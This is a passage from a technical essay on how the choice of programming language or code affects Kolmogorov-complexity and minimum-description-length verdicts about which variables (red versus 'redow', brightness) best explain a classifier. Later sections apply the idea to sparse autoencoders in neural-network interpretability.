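The two interpreters can have very different lengths. Müller starts with an ordinary machine and a string *s* of a million coin tosses, then defines a strange machine that outputs *s* when its program is 0 and, when a program begins with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The strange machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the reverse takes about a million bits. The complexity of *s* is 1 bit on the strange machine and almost certainly about a million on the ordinary one. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

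A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a text whose shortest program has 300 million bits, or for a statement about strings that grow without limit. *Law without law* (2017) makes the standard use of the invariance theorem, which is to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything by it. But the test for a colour may take only tens or hundreds of bits, and the theorem then allows it to have almost any length in another language.

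### The size of real interpreters

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that for reasonable machines the constant is "of reasonable size". The computer scientist John Tromp has produced specific figures. He designed binary lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program is a function. The code 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in 0 refers to a variable. The table gives the sizes of some interpreters, taken from Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus*, his *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006), and the notes on his entry to the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs.

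| Language that the interpreter runs | Language it is written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Brainfuck (eight instructions) | A byte-based version of binary lambda calculus | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 |
| Roger Penrose's code for Turing machines | Itself | 5,495 |

These are upper bounds, because someone may find a shorter interpreter. Tromp's own universal machine took 236 bits in 2006 and later 232.

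Some infinite sets have shorter descriptions than these interpreters. Tromp gives a 167-bit program that prints, for each number in turn, whether it is prime. The program is a fifth as long as the Brainfuck interpreter in the table. It is also much shorter than the constant in the additivity rule, which Lemeire and Buijsman's definitions rely on. For the easy half of that rule, Tromp shows that a constant of 657 bits is enough on his machine. If we ignored differences of that size, we could not tell whether "prime" was a unit.

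### Three complexities in one comparison

The decomposition test compares a set *S* with two parts by the gap

*K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂|*S*₁\*) − *K*(*S*)

A change of language can alter each of the three terms by up to *c*. In the worst case, the description of each part gets longer by *c* and the description of the whole gets shorter by *c*, so the gap grows by 3*c*. There is also a small correction, because *S*₁\* is a different program in the new language. The additivity rule merges the first two terms into one, which reduces the shift to 2*c* plus the rule's own constants in both languages.

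If *c* were 829 bits, the possible shift of 3*c* would be 2,487 bits, while red was a unit in the repaired small code by a margin of 3 bits. A finer hue scale would not help much either. Cutting red at an arbitrary hue takes log *N* extra bits on a scale with *N* steps, so those extra bits would exceed the possible shift only if the scale had more than 2²⁴⁸⁷ steps, compared with roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

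### A language with a word for redow

A worst-case bound doesn't prove that any verdict changes, but it is easy to construct a language that changes one. We can apply Müller's trick to the small code for hues. Let the description 0 stand for redow (red or yellow), and put a 1 in front of every description in the old code. Redow now takes 1 bit. Red and yellow take 17 bits each, 34 together, so redow is a unit by a wide margin. When the pigeon trained on red and yellow pecks, the explanation is now "redow". The pigeon hasn't changed, and no description has grown by more than one bit.

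One could object that the new language still treats red as the simpler idea and merely adds an odd abbreviation. Another language addresses this objection. It has 256 basic colour words of 8 bits each, including "redow" and "redange", which means "red or orange". It has no words for red, orange or yellow, but its speakers can combine two words with "and" or "and not", which take 3 bits each. Red is "redow and redange", and yellow is "redow and not redange".

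| | Small code | Small code with 0 for redow | Code with redow and redange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Redow, as a whole | 32 | 1 | 8 |
| Redow, as red and yellow | 32 | 34 | 22 |

In the last column, yellow adds only 3 bits to red, because it reuses both words and changes the connective. Redow still counts as a unit, by 14 bits. Red has become the constructed variable, because it is the intersection of two uniform sets, neither containing the other, and naming those sets takes 16 bits, fewer than the 19 for red itself. By definition 8, the original pigeon, which pecks only at red, would therefore peck because the target was redow and redange.

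Defining both new words in the small code takes 48 bits (32 for redow and 16 for redange), which is a tiny translation constant by the standards of the theory.

### Brightness in two colour codings

The languages with "redow" are artificial, but HSV and RGB, two colour codings in everyday use, represent brightness differently. RGB gives the intensities of a colour's red, green and blue components. Suppose that a condition in either coding names one coordinate (2 bits) and a minimum for it (8 bits).

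In HSV, "brightly coloured" is the single condition that the value is at least *t*, which takes 10 bits. In RGB it takes three conditions joined by "or", one for each primary. The condition on red takes 10 bits, and the other two take 2 bits each because they reuse *t*. The total is 14 bits whether we state the conditions as one variable or as three, so "brightly coloured" decomposes. Dividing it this way takes more bits in HSV, where the intensity of red is not a coordinate and has to be computed from hue, saturation and value.

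If a pigeon pecks at bright targets and sees a bright yellow one, HSV gives one explanation for the peck, that the target was bright. RGB gives two, that the target had a high intensity of red and that it had a high intensity of green, because a colour is bright in RGB if any of its three intensities is high. A colour is dark in RGB only if all three intensities are below *t*, so "dark" does not split into a separate explanation for each primary as "bright" does, although HSV treats the two alike.

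Image files usually store colours as RGB, so a network that classifies photographs normally receives brightness spread across three intensities, not as the single variable it is in the HSV coding that Lemeire and Buijsman appeal to. HSV brightness is the largest of the three intensities, so a language with an instruction for "largest" can compute it in a few bits. The verdict depends on whether those bits count as part of the language or part of the description.

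### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised the best-known version of this problem in 1955. Call something grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the choice of basic terms. If "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, green if not) are the basic words, one has to define green as "grue if observed, otherwise bleen".

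Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to program length. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, a continuation of the data is more probable when the programs that produce it are shorter. After ten zeros, we would like the theory to predict another zero, and in Python a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth. But the program that switches is shorter on what Neth calls "gruesome" universal machines.

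Redow and red are related in much the same way. Each is definable from the other with one extra word, each looks composite in the other's language, and universality gives no reason to prefer either language. But redow is the harder case, because observation cannot decide between it and red. Green and grue lead to different predictions, so the next emerald can refute one of them. In Solomonoff's theory, predictions based on different machines systematically converge as data accumulate, and a machine that gave a one high probability after ten zeros loses most of its influence when the eleventh digit is another zero. With "red" and "redow", everyone agrees that the pigeon pecks at red and yellow targets, and both explanations of its peck at a red target are true, so more pecks cannot show which is the better unit.

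Neth argues that convergence is less reassuring than it seems, even for prediction. Solomonoff's probabilities are uncomputable, so a real predictor has to use computable approximations, and these do not always converge. Using approximations to answer the objection from uncomputability therefore undermines the usual answer to the objection from language dependence, which is that predictions converge.

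### Looking for a natural language

If one language were the natural one, a verdict in that language would count for more than a verdict in the language of redow and redange. An obvious candidate is the simplest universal language, and *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several tiny machines, so that theorems can give actual numbers of bits instead of unspecified constants. But which language is simplest depends on the language used to describe them. In Tromp's 2006 paper, the interpreter for combinatory logic, which builds every program from two basic operations, takes 124 bits when written in binary lambda calculus. The interpreter for lambda calculus takes 210, so combinatory logic seems simpler. But if each interpreter is written in the language it interprets, lambda calculus needs 210 bits and combinatory logic 263, which reverses the order. In any case, the smallest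 machine has no colour words, so it is unclear why its users should find red more basic than redow.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a single machine. His idea was that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, as his machine with a million built-in coin tosses is. He imagined a random walk among universal machines:

1. Start with any universal machine and give it one random bit as the beginning of its program.
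2. What the machine does with the rest of its program, now that it has read this bit, defines another machine. If the new machine is universal, move to it. (At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine.)
3. Repeat, and record how often the walk visits each machine.

Müller proved that the frequencies do not settle down to fixed values independent of the starting point, so they cannot give each machine a natural weight for averaging complexities over all machines. He constructed an endless series of machines, which he called the "Markoff Chaney virus", in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the series at the beginning has at least a 28% chance of following it forever, and a walk that does so never settles into stable frequencies.

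Some restricted collections of machines have stable frequencies. But if we rename the outputs of all the machines in such a collection by a fixed computable rule, the new collection has stable frequencies too, and we have no reason to treat the original as the right one. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, because people can always encode the same objects as strings in different ways. His argument is about what any solution would have to overcome, and he does not offer it as a formal proof. The argument fits the colour case well. If we renumber the hues so that yellow comes directly after red and orange after yellow, redow becomes a single interval and "red or orange" becomes two intervals.

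Accepting only languages with short interpreters isn't enough, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy because it expects any deviation to end all reward. It stays with the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so is above some small number ε. For ε = 1/1000, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The length of the program that lets the ordinary machine imitate the bad one depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine and of the policy, so it can also be modest if the policy is simple. A limit on interpreter length therefore need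 not exclude the bad machine. Leike and Hutter add that such a limit only moves the choice to the reference machine whose language is used to measure the interpreters.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg questions whether program length measures simplicity at all. His slides, *Occam's data-compressor*, present an argument sometimes given for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favor compressible data and are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity is reliable. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg translates this argument into Bayesian terms and concludes that it does not justify the razor. He argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that the patterns in the data are computable. He returned to the criticism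 in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

Sterkenburg writes about prediction, and one could reject Occam's razor and still prefer short explanations. But Lemeire and Buijsman chose Kolmogorov complexity because they wanted an objective measure. If Sterkenburg is right, the success of Solomonoff's predictors is not evidence that the measure tracks simplicity. The only evidence left would then be that its verdicts agree with our judgements about pigeons, and that agreement depends on the programming language.

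### The line between structure and noise

The verdict still depends on the language when a description is split into structure and noise. The simplest adequate model of the thousand biased tosses, the set of strings with 250 ones, took 10 bits, far fewer than any interpreter in the table above. In a language whose default is that a quarter of the digits are ones, the same model takes almost no bits, and the tosses of a fair coin need a stated model instead. On a machine with the particular string built in, like Müller's strange machine, the set containing only that string takes about one bit and leaves no noise.

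The problem is worse if any program may serve as the model and its input as the noise. The model can then be an interpreter for a universal language, and the input can be the shortest program for the string in that language. Their total length is within a constant of the minimum, so the model never needs to be longer than the interpreter, however intricate the string is. Peter Bloem, Steven de Rooij and Pieter Adriaans raised difficulties of this kind in *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), and they doubt that an objective measure of structure is possible.

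### Requiring agreement between languages

Perhaps a variable should count as a unit only if it is one in many languages, but no variable is a unit in all universal languages. Any set with at least two members can be split into two smaller sets, and we can build a machine on which the programs 00 and 01 test for those two sets, while a 1 followed by any old program runs that program as before. The parts now take at most 4 bits together. The whole takes one bit more than it used to, so it decomposes unless it had a program of fewer than three bits. Müller's trick does the opposite and turns any set into a unit. Apart from trivial cases, every verdict is therefore reversed on some machine.

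We could allow only languages with small translation constants between them. The bound of 3*c* then guarantees that a unit in one of the languages is a unit in all of them, but only if its margin is greater than 3*c*. The margin can't be greater than the number of bits taken by the shortest division. Halving took only 3 bits in the small code, so the guarantee would require translation constants of less than one bit.

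It is more practical to list some languages that people actually use and check the verdict in each. Redow does fairly badly in such a survey because it takes two intervals on the hue scale, two branches in a decision tree and two colour words in English. Brightness is a unit in HSV but not in RGB. The survey supports one of Lemeire and Buijsman's two main examples and leaves the other undecided, but this result depends on which languages we list.

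### Structure that short programs share

Another hope is that the best descriptions of the same thing have parts in common, whatever language they use. *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*, a forum post, derives a result in this direction. Suppose two programs for some data *D* are both about as short as possible. One first generates an intermediate string *A* and then produces *D* from it, and the other does the same with a string *B*. The post's example is a record of a person's behaviour, where *A* might be a library for simulating physics and *B* a library for modelling beliefs and preferences. The derivation takes a few steps, all of them approximate:

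1. Since going through *A* costs nothing extra, *K*(*D*) ≈ *K*(*A*) + *K*(*D*|*A*).
2. By the additivity rule, the right-hand side is the complexity of *A* and *D* together. So *A* adds almost nothing to *D*, and *K*(*A*|*D*) ≈ 0.
3. The same holds for *B*, and so *K*(*A*, *B*|*D*) ≈ 0.
4. By the additivity rule again, *K*(*D*) ≈ *K*(*A*, *B*) + *K*(*D*|*A*, *B*).

There is therefore a third program, about as short as the other two, that generates both libraries and then uses them to produce the data. If the libraries have nothing in common, the last stage needs both, because it would be much longer with only one.

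One commenter objected that the third program might not use the libraries in a meaningful way, since it could generate *D* from *A* and then find *B* by searching through programs. The post calls the result "kind of toy", since real programs would first define shared tools that both stages need. The result is also hard to use for choosing variables, because it shows that two good descriptions can be combined without showing that either is better. If one program describes the pigeon with red and yellow and another with redow and redange, a third may use all four. The approximations also ignore terms that would be larger than the whole description of a colour.

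### Starting from what the classifier or the listener has

The remaining replies accept that the verdict is relative and try to make it relative to something that matters. Lemeire and Buijsman suggest one reference point in their remark about signals from the pigeon's brain: the features available to the classifier. We would measure the length of every description given those features, so we would no longer choose between HSV and RGB ourselves. Describing brightness would take three variables for a network that receives RGB and one for a network that receives HSV.

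This rule is reasonable if the explanation should reflect how the classifier works. But we still need a language for combining the features. Even in RGB, whether brightness is a unit depends on whether "the largest of the three intensities" is one instruction or several. The rule also gives little help with photographs, where the features are pixel values and both "coffee cup" and "medium-sized object" require long programs.

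The alternative is to start from the concepts of the person who receives the explanation. This fits another motive that Lemeire and Buijsman mention, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which speakers should be informative, relevant and brief. Brevity depends on the words the listener already has. Most people have a single word for red but not for redow, which explains the preference for red. Experiments could in principle establish which concepts a given group uses.

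As a result, the theory no longer explains why red is a better variable than redow for people who have both words, because anything with a familiar name counts as a unit. A painter who thinks in terms of warm colours would treat red, orange and yellow as one variable, while someone without that term would list three. That may be right for an account of helpful communication, but philosophers wanted much more from a solution to the variables problem. They were asking which variables people ought to use, including when their present ones are poor.

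Neither starting point removes the translation constant, because conditional complexity also depends on the machine. Once the listener has a concept, referring to it takes only a few bits, and the machine's overheads can outweigh them. Comparing such short descriptions therefore requires stating exactly how many bits each name and connective takes.

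## Minimum description length with a stated code

Statisticians have long used codes in which every length is stated. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle of minimum description length (MDL), on which Fayyad and Irani based their rule for cutting a scale. To apply it, a statistician chooses a class of candidate models and a code for them before looking at the data, then selects the model that gives the data the shortest description. The chosen class and code take the place of the universal machine. Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the code must be restricted enough that we can always compute the shortest description it allows, but general enough to compress much of what we would intuitively call regular.

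### Probabilities as code lengths

A model in this setting assigns probabilities to possible data, such as a record of when a pigeon pecked, and any such assignment corresponds to a code. Consider a code that uses the words 0, 10 and 11 for three messages. The words are self-delimiting, because none is the beginning of another. But short words are scarce, because once 0 is in use, every other word has to start with 1. The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. Code words with lengths *L*(*z*) can exist only if

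Σ 2^(−*L*(*z*)) ≤ 1

Probabilities also cannot add up to more than 1, so every probability distribution *P* has a code that describes *z* in −log *P*(*z*) bits, rounded up. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 suit messages with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼.

If a model gives a peck a probability of 0.9, a peck takes 0.15 bits to record and a failure to peck takes 3.32. Nine pecks and one failure then take 4.7 bits, compared with 10 bits in a code that treats the two outcomes as equally likely. Fractions of a bit are not a problem, because rounding up the total adds less than one bit.

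### One peck rate or two

Rissanen's original version of MDL used a two-part code, which minimises

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the model, including the values of its parameters, and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to state the data with the model's probabilities. A more detailed model usually shortens the second part and lengthens the first.

A peck rate observed over *n* trials can be any of *n* + 1 fractions, so stating it exactly takes log(*n* + 1) bits. We don't need that much precision, because rates that differ by less than about 1/√*n* give almost the same length for the data. It is enough to distinguish about √*n* rates, which takes ½ log *n* bits. For *n* = 1,000, this is about 5 bits instead of 10.

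Suppose a pigeon pecks at red targets in 90% of trials and at yellow targets in 80%. The definitions based on sets do not apply, because neither colour is sufficient for pecking. But we can still use MDL to decide whether to keep the merged variable "redow" (red or yellow), with a single peck rate of 85%, or split it into red and yellow, with separate rates.

With a peck rate of *p*, the best code uses an average of −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*) bits per trial, which is 0.469 bits at a peck rate of 90%, 0.722 at 80% and 0.610 at 85%. The table gives the totals in bits.

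| | 10 trials per colour | 1,000 trials per colour |
|---|---|---|
| Data with one rate | 20 × 0.610 = 12.20 | 2,000 × 0.610 = 1,219.7 |
| Data with two rates | 10 × 0.469 + 10 × 0.722 = 11.91 | 1,000 × 0.469 + 1,000 × 0.722 = 1,190.9 |
| **Saved by splitting** | **0.29** | **28.8** |
| Stating one rate | ½ log 20 = 2.16 | ½ log 2,000 = 5.48 |
| Stating two rates | 2 × ½ log 10 = 3.32 | 2 × ½ log 1,000 = 9.97 |
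| **Added by splitting** | **1.16** | **4.48** |

With 10 trials per colour, splitting the variable saves about 0.3 bits and adds about 1.2, so the variable stays merged. With 1,000 trials per colour, splitting saves about 29 bits and adds about 4.5, so the variable is split. Doubling the number of trials doubles the saving but increases the addition by only half a bit, and the two are equal at roughly 100 trials per colour.

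The result for 10 trials leaves open whether the pigeon treats the colours differently. It pecked at nine red targets and eight yellow ones, and a difference of one peck is too little evidence to justify a second rate. Grünwald accordingly treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, without implying that simple models are more likely to be true.

### Codes that do not state the parameters

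The two-part code has a weakness similar to that of the machines with built-in strings, because we can choose any code for the models. We could give the pair "90% and 80%" a one-bit code word, and the variable would split after 10 trials. Even if we fix the code in advance, we still have many codes to choose from. Grünwald notes that for many classes of models, any fixed code leads to the right model with enough data. But with little data, different codes can favour different models.

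Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids stating the parameters by predicting each outcome from the earlier ones and encoding it with the predicted probabilities. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, suggest adding half a peck and half a failure to the counts. Using the observed peck rate alone would give a failure a probability of zero after one peck, so the code would have no codeword for it. With the added counts, the first peck has a probability of ½ and takes 1 bit, a second takes 0.42 bits and a third takes 0.26. A receiver who knows the rule can make the same predictions, so the sender doesn't have to send a peck rate.

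The same idea works for models with far too many parameters to send. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on a particular task. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, the same training inputs and an agreed training procedure, but only Alice has the correct answers. She sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both then update their copies. Bob ends up with the trained model without receiving its parameters, which might have taken billions of bits. The total number of bits sent depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples. For the pigeon, the order makes no difference, because the rule of adding halves gives a total that depends only on the number of pecks and failures.

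A third code, normalised maximum likelihood (NML), starts from the best-fitting model for each possible record. We would like to give every record the highest probability that any peck rate gives it, but these probabilities add up to more than 1. Ten pecks in a row already have a probability of 1 at a rate of 100%, and ten failures have a probability of 1 at a rate of 0%. NML therefore divides by the total:

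*P*_NML(*x*) = *P*(*x*|θ̂(*x*)) / Σ_y *P*(*y*|θ̂(*y*))

where θ̂(*x*) is the rate that fits record *x* best and the sum covers all records *y* of the same length. For ten trials the sum is 4.66, so every record takes log 4.66 = 2.2 bits more than it would at its own best rate. No other code has as small an excess in the worst case. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of models in the class that the data can tell apart. On this reading, 10 trials can distinguish between four and five peck rates, and 1,000 trials can distinguish about 40.

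NML also accounts for differences in flexibility between models with the same number of parameters. Gustav Fechner and S. S. Stevens proposed different laws for how perceived brightness depends on the intensity of light, each with two parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it had not produced the data. NML adds more bits for Stevens's law because it is more flexible.

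All three codes give the same verdicts on the pigeon:

| Code | 10 trials per colour | 1,000 trials per colour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part, with ½ log *n* per rate | Merged is shorter by 0.9 bits | Split is shorter by 24.3 bits |
| Prequential | Merged is shorter by 1.3 bits | Split is shorter by 23.9 bits |
| NML | Merged is shorter by 1.5 bits | Split is shorter by 23.9 bits |

Information theorists call codes like these "universal", but only relative to a class of models. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) defines a universal code as one that is at most order log *n* longer than the code given by the best-fitting model in the class.

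### Different behaviour and disjunctive concepts

The calculation tests whether the pigeon responds differently to red and yellow. K-decomposability is supposed to show whether the concept "redow" is a disjunction, which does not depend on how pigeons respond. Either test can give a positive result when the other gives a negative one.

If the pigeon pecks at both colours equally often, splitting saves nothing and adds about 4.5 bits after 1,000 trials per colour. The original redow pigeon always pecked at both, so MDL keeps redow whole, whereas Lemeire and Buijsman divide it. If a pigeon pecks at 90% of scarlet targets and 80% of crimson ones, MDL will split red after enough trials, although Lemeire and Buijsman regard it as a unit.

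MDL supplies the measure of economy that Woodward's account lacked. Each unnecessary value of a variable, such as a separate one for every shade of red, adds roughly half of log *n* bits to the description length. But MDL treats redow and "brightly coloured" alike, because it merges any colours that get the same response. Lemeire and Buijsman meant their two examples to have different results.

The earlier example with 300 targets divided redow only because its models were intervals on the hue scale and the pigeon ignored orange. A model class that allows any grouping of colours would put red and yellow together and orange on its own.

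### What the choice of class decides

The lengths for the pigeon can be checked with a calculator, but *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, notes that codes such as NML are not always computationally feasible. For some common classes, including normal distributions with an unrestricted mean, the sum in the NML formula is infinite, so we have to add a preference for some parameter values to get a usable code.

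Where NML works, it removes one kind of dependence on language. The code lengths are the same whether we describe the pigeon by its peck rate or by the odds of a peck. New words for colours don't change them either, as long as we compare the same two models. But we still have to decide which models to compare. If the class allows a cut at any of 256 hues, stating the cut takes another 8 bits, and splitting becomes worthwhile only after a little over 400 trials per colour.

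We also have to decide which models count as simple. The merged model is the special case of the split model in which the two rates are equal. Someone could instead single out the case in which the rates add to 100%. Only one number would then be needed to describe a pigeon that pecked at 90% of red targets and 10% of yellow ones. Grünwald gives a similar example and concedes that different ways of dividing a large class of models can be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples. He adds that every method for choosing models and parameters together has this problem.

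A restricted class also misses some regularities. If a pigeon skips exactly every tenth red target, a short program can describe its behaviour, but a model with a fixed peck rate needs 469 bits for 1,000 trials because it treats the skipped targets as random. In MDL, noise is whatever the chosen class cannot compress, and another class might compress it. MDL can also select a poor model when no model in the class is close to the process that produced the data.

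Lemeire and Buijsman preferred Kolmogorov complexity for this reason, describing it as more general because MDL is mainly a way to find the best model within "an a priori chosen model class". They allow MDL in its place, but the replacement is straightforward only for the part of MDL that describes the model, because their definitions compare descriptions of sets and have no term for data. A stated code for sets gives something like the small code for hues. Adding *L*(*D*|*M*), the length of the data given the model, changes the question to whether the parts behave differently.

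Some work that uses the name MDL has no code. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee et al., 2026) describes a system that explains how one picture changed into another by a series of operations, such as a rotation followed by a move to the left. To avoid needlessly long explanations, the system multiplies the error remaining after *k* steps by λ*ᵏ*, where λ is greater than 1, and picks the *k* with the lowest result. If λ were 1.1, an extra step would be worthwhile only if it reduced the error by more than about 9%. But λ does not come from the length of any description, so with a different value the system could divide the same change into a different number of steps.

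### Decision trees and the chessboard

Decision trees are a popular restricted language for explaining classifiers. A tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Lemeire and Buijsman draw one for the pigeon that pecks at red and yellow. It first tests whether the target is red and, if not, whether it is yellow. Two leaves have the output "peck", and each gives one of the two explanations that Lemeire and Buijsman prefer to "redow". They conclude that each test uses an optimal variable and each leaf has the right level of abstraction for explaining a single output.

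This works because red and yellow do not overlap. The earlier pigeon, however, pecks at anything that is red or triangular. If the tree tests for red first, a blue triangle reaches the leaf "triangular and not red", but by their own definition the explanation should be "triangular", which covers more inputs. A red triangle reaches only the leaf for red, although both features explain the peck.

A decision tree describes their chessboard inefficiently, although a short parity rule (row plus column is even) picks out the black squares. If each test compares the row or the column with a fixed number, each leaf covers a rectangular block. Any block of two or more squares contains both colours, so the tree needs 64 leaves. Stating the colour of each leaf takes 64 bits, as many as listing the colours without a tree, and encoding the 63 tests takes additional bits.

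A procedure that adds one test at a time, and only when it saves bits, would never add a first test. Every row and column has four black squares and four white ones, so any straight cut leaves equal numbers of each colour on both sides and saves nothing. With this language, MDL would classify the chessboard as noise. The full tree does no better as an explanation, because it explains why a particular square is black only by giving its position, such as row 3, column 5. The parity rule gives a reason that applies to all 32 black squares.

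### Patterns, constraints and prototypes

Lemeire and Buijsman explain the difference by distinguishing patterns from constraints. A pattern is a regularity that reduces Kolmogorov complexity, such as the arrangement of pixels that forms a rectangle. A constraint limits the value of an input variable or of a pattern's parameter, such as the rectangle's size or colour, and they say it does not reduce Kolmogorov complexity. A tree can state constraints briefly, but simple conditions cannot briefly describe the layers of pixel operations that a neural network uses to recognise a rectangle.

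The difference is large but one of degree. Suppose a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels shows one filled rectangle. Listing the pixels takes 10,000 bits. If we know that the picture shows a rectangle, we only need to state its edges, which takes about 25 bits. Knowing that the rectangle is more than half as wide as the picture saves another 2 bits. So the constraint also shortens the description, but by far less than the pattern does.

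Which properties count as patterns also depends on the inputs. If another program has already listed the shapes in the picture, "rectangle" is a value of an input variable, and a tree can test for it in one step.

Lemeire and Buijsman point to a 2021 proposal by Nauta and colleagues that lets trees handle patterns by using prototypes. Each test compares the input with a prototype, which represents a set of similar instances, instead of comparing a single number with a threshold. A tree for the coffee network might compare part of a photograph with a typical cup. Such a tree can be short and use concepts that people recognise.

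Much of the description is then in the prototypes and the procedure that measures similarity. Prototypes would not help with the chessboard if similarity meant closeness, since the squares that share an edge with a black square are all white. They would help if the procedure already treated the black squares as alike, but then the procedure would contain the parity rule. A fair count of bits has to include the procedure, which may be a neural network with millions of parameters. If all the trees being compared use the same network, its length cancels out, and only the prototypes and the structure of each tree affect the choice between them.

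## Deciding what counts as one part of a neural network

A tree of prototypes uses a neural network to measure similarity but does not explain that network. To explain it, we have to describe it in terms of parts, and nobody knows in advance what the parts are, so the variables problem arises again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned, have tried using description length to choose the parts.

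### Neurons, latents and feature splitting

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, mostly by multiplying them by matrices and applying simple nonlinear functions. The numbers in the matrices are the network's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input.

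Although neurons are the obvious candidates for parts because each produces one activation, many respond to several unrelated things, and one computation can involve neurons in several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Superposition seems to be part of the reason. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if each property has its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. These directions overlap a little, but they rarely interfere much if few of the properties are present at once.

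Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and a strength for each token. For any given token, most latents have a strength of zero. Training reduces both the error in the rewritten activations and the number of latents in use. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary.

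The size of the dictionary affects which latents appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. This is called feature splitting, and as with red and its shades, we have to decide whether "base64" is one variable or three. Some splits add a useful distinction, but others seem pointless, such as dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

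### Counting bits instead of latents

If the only goal is to use few latents per token, a larger dictionary is always at least as good. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every list of activations in the data. One latent per token is then enough, but the dictionary has merely memorised the data.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. Suppose we send a network's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each token we name the active latents and give their strengths. If *L*₀ latents are active, the dictionary has *D* entries and each strength takes *B* bits, the message takes at most about

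*L*₀ × (*B* + log *D*)

bits. Enlarging the dictionary may reduce the number of active latents, but it makes each one longer to name.

They illustrated the formula with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using 7 bits for each strength:

| What we send for each token | Numbers sent | Bits given in the paper | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents from a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
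| The activations themselves | 768 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent from a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for the giant dictionary seems to be an error. Naming one of its entries takes 1,999 bits, and the paper appears to have multiplied this by 7 instead of adding 7. The ordinary sparse autoencoder still gives the shortest description, but partly because it is less accurate. It captures 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods are exact.

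These figures leave out the dictionary because we send it only once. This is reasonable for the dictionary of 25,000 entries. At 8 bits per number, it takes about 154 million bits, and saving nearly 4,000 bits per token makes up for that after about 39,000 tokens. But the giant dictionary has more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries, so no amount of data would make up for its length. Counting that length rules out memorisation far more decisively than the 2,006 bits do.

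Ayonrinde and colleagues then used description length to choose an autoencoder for the handwritten digits in MNIST:

1. They set the largest acceptable reconstruction error, a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents, all of which reached that error.
3. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as the error limit allowed, to about 5 bits each.
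4. They calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value, and chose the autoencoder with the shortest total.

Small dictionaries needed many active latents, which looked like small fragments of digits, and most of the bits encoded how strongly each one was active. In large dictionaries, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and most of the bits identified which latents were active. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share, which are probably the parts a person would choose.

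However, the choice depends on the error limit, which description length does not determine. Leask and colleagues list eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The formula above, again with 7 bits per strength, gives about 584 bits per token for the smallest and about 1,035 for the largest, while the mean squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14. The smallest is the best choice if an error of 2.72 is acceptable, but only the largest meets a limit of 1.2.

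### Understanding each latent separately

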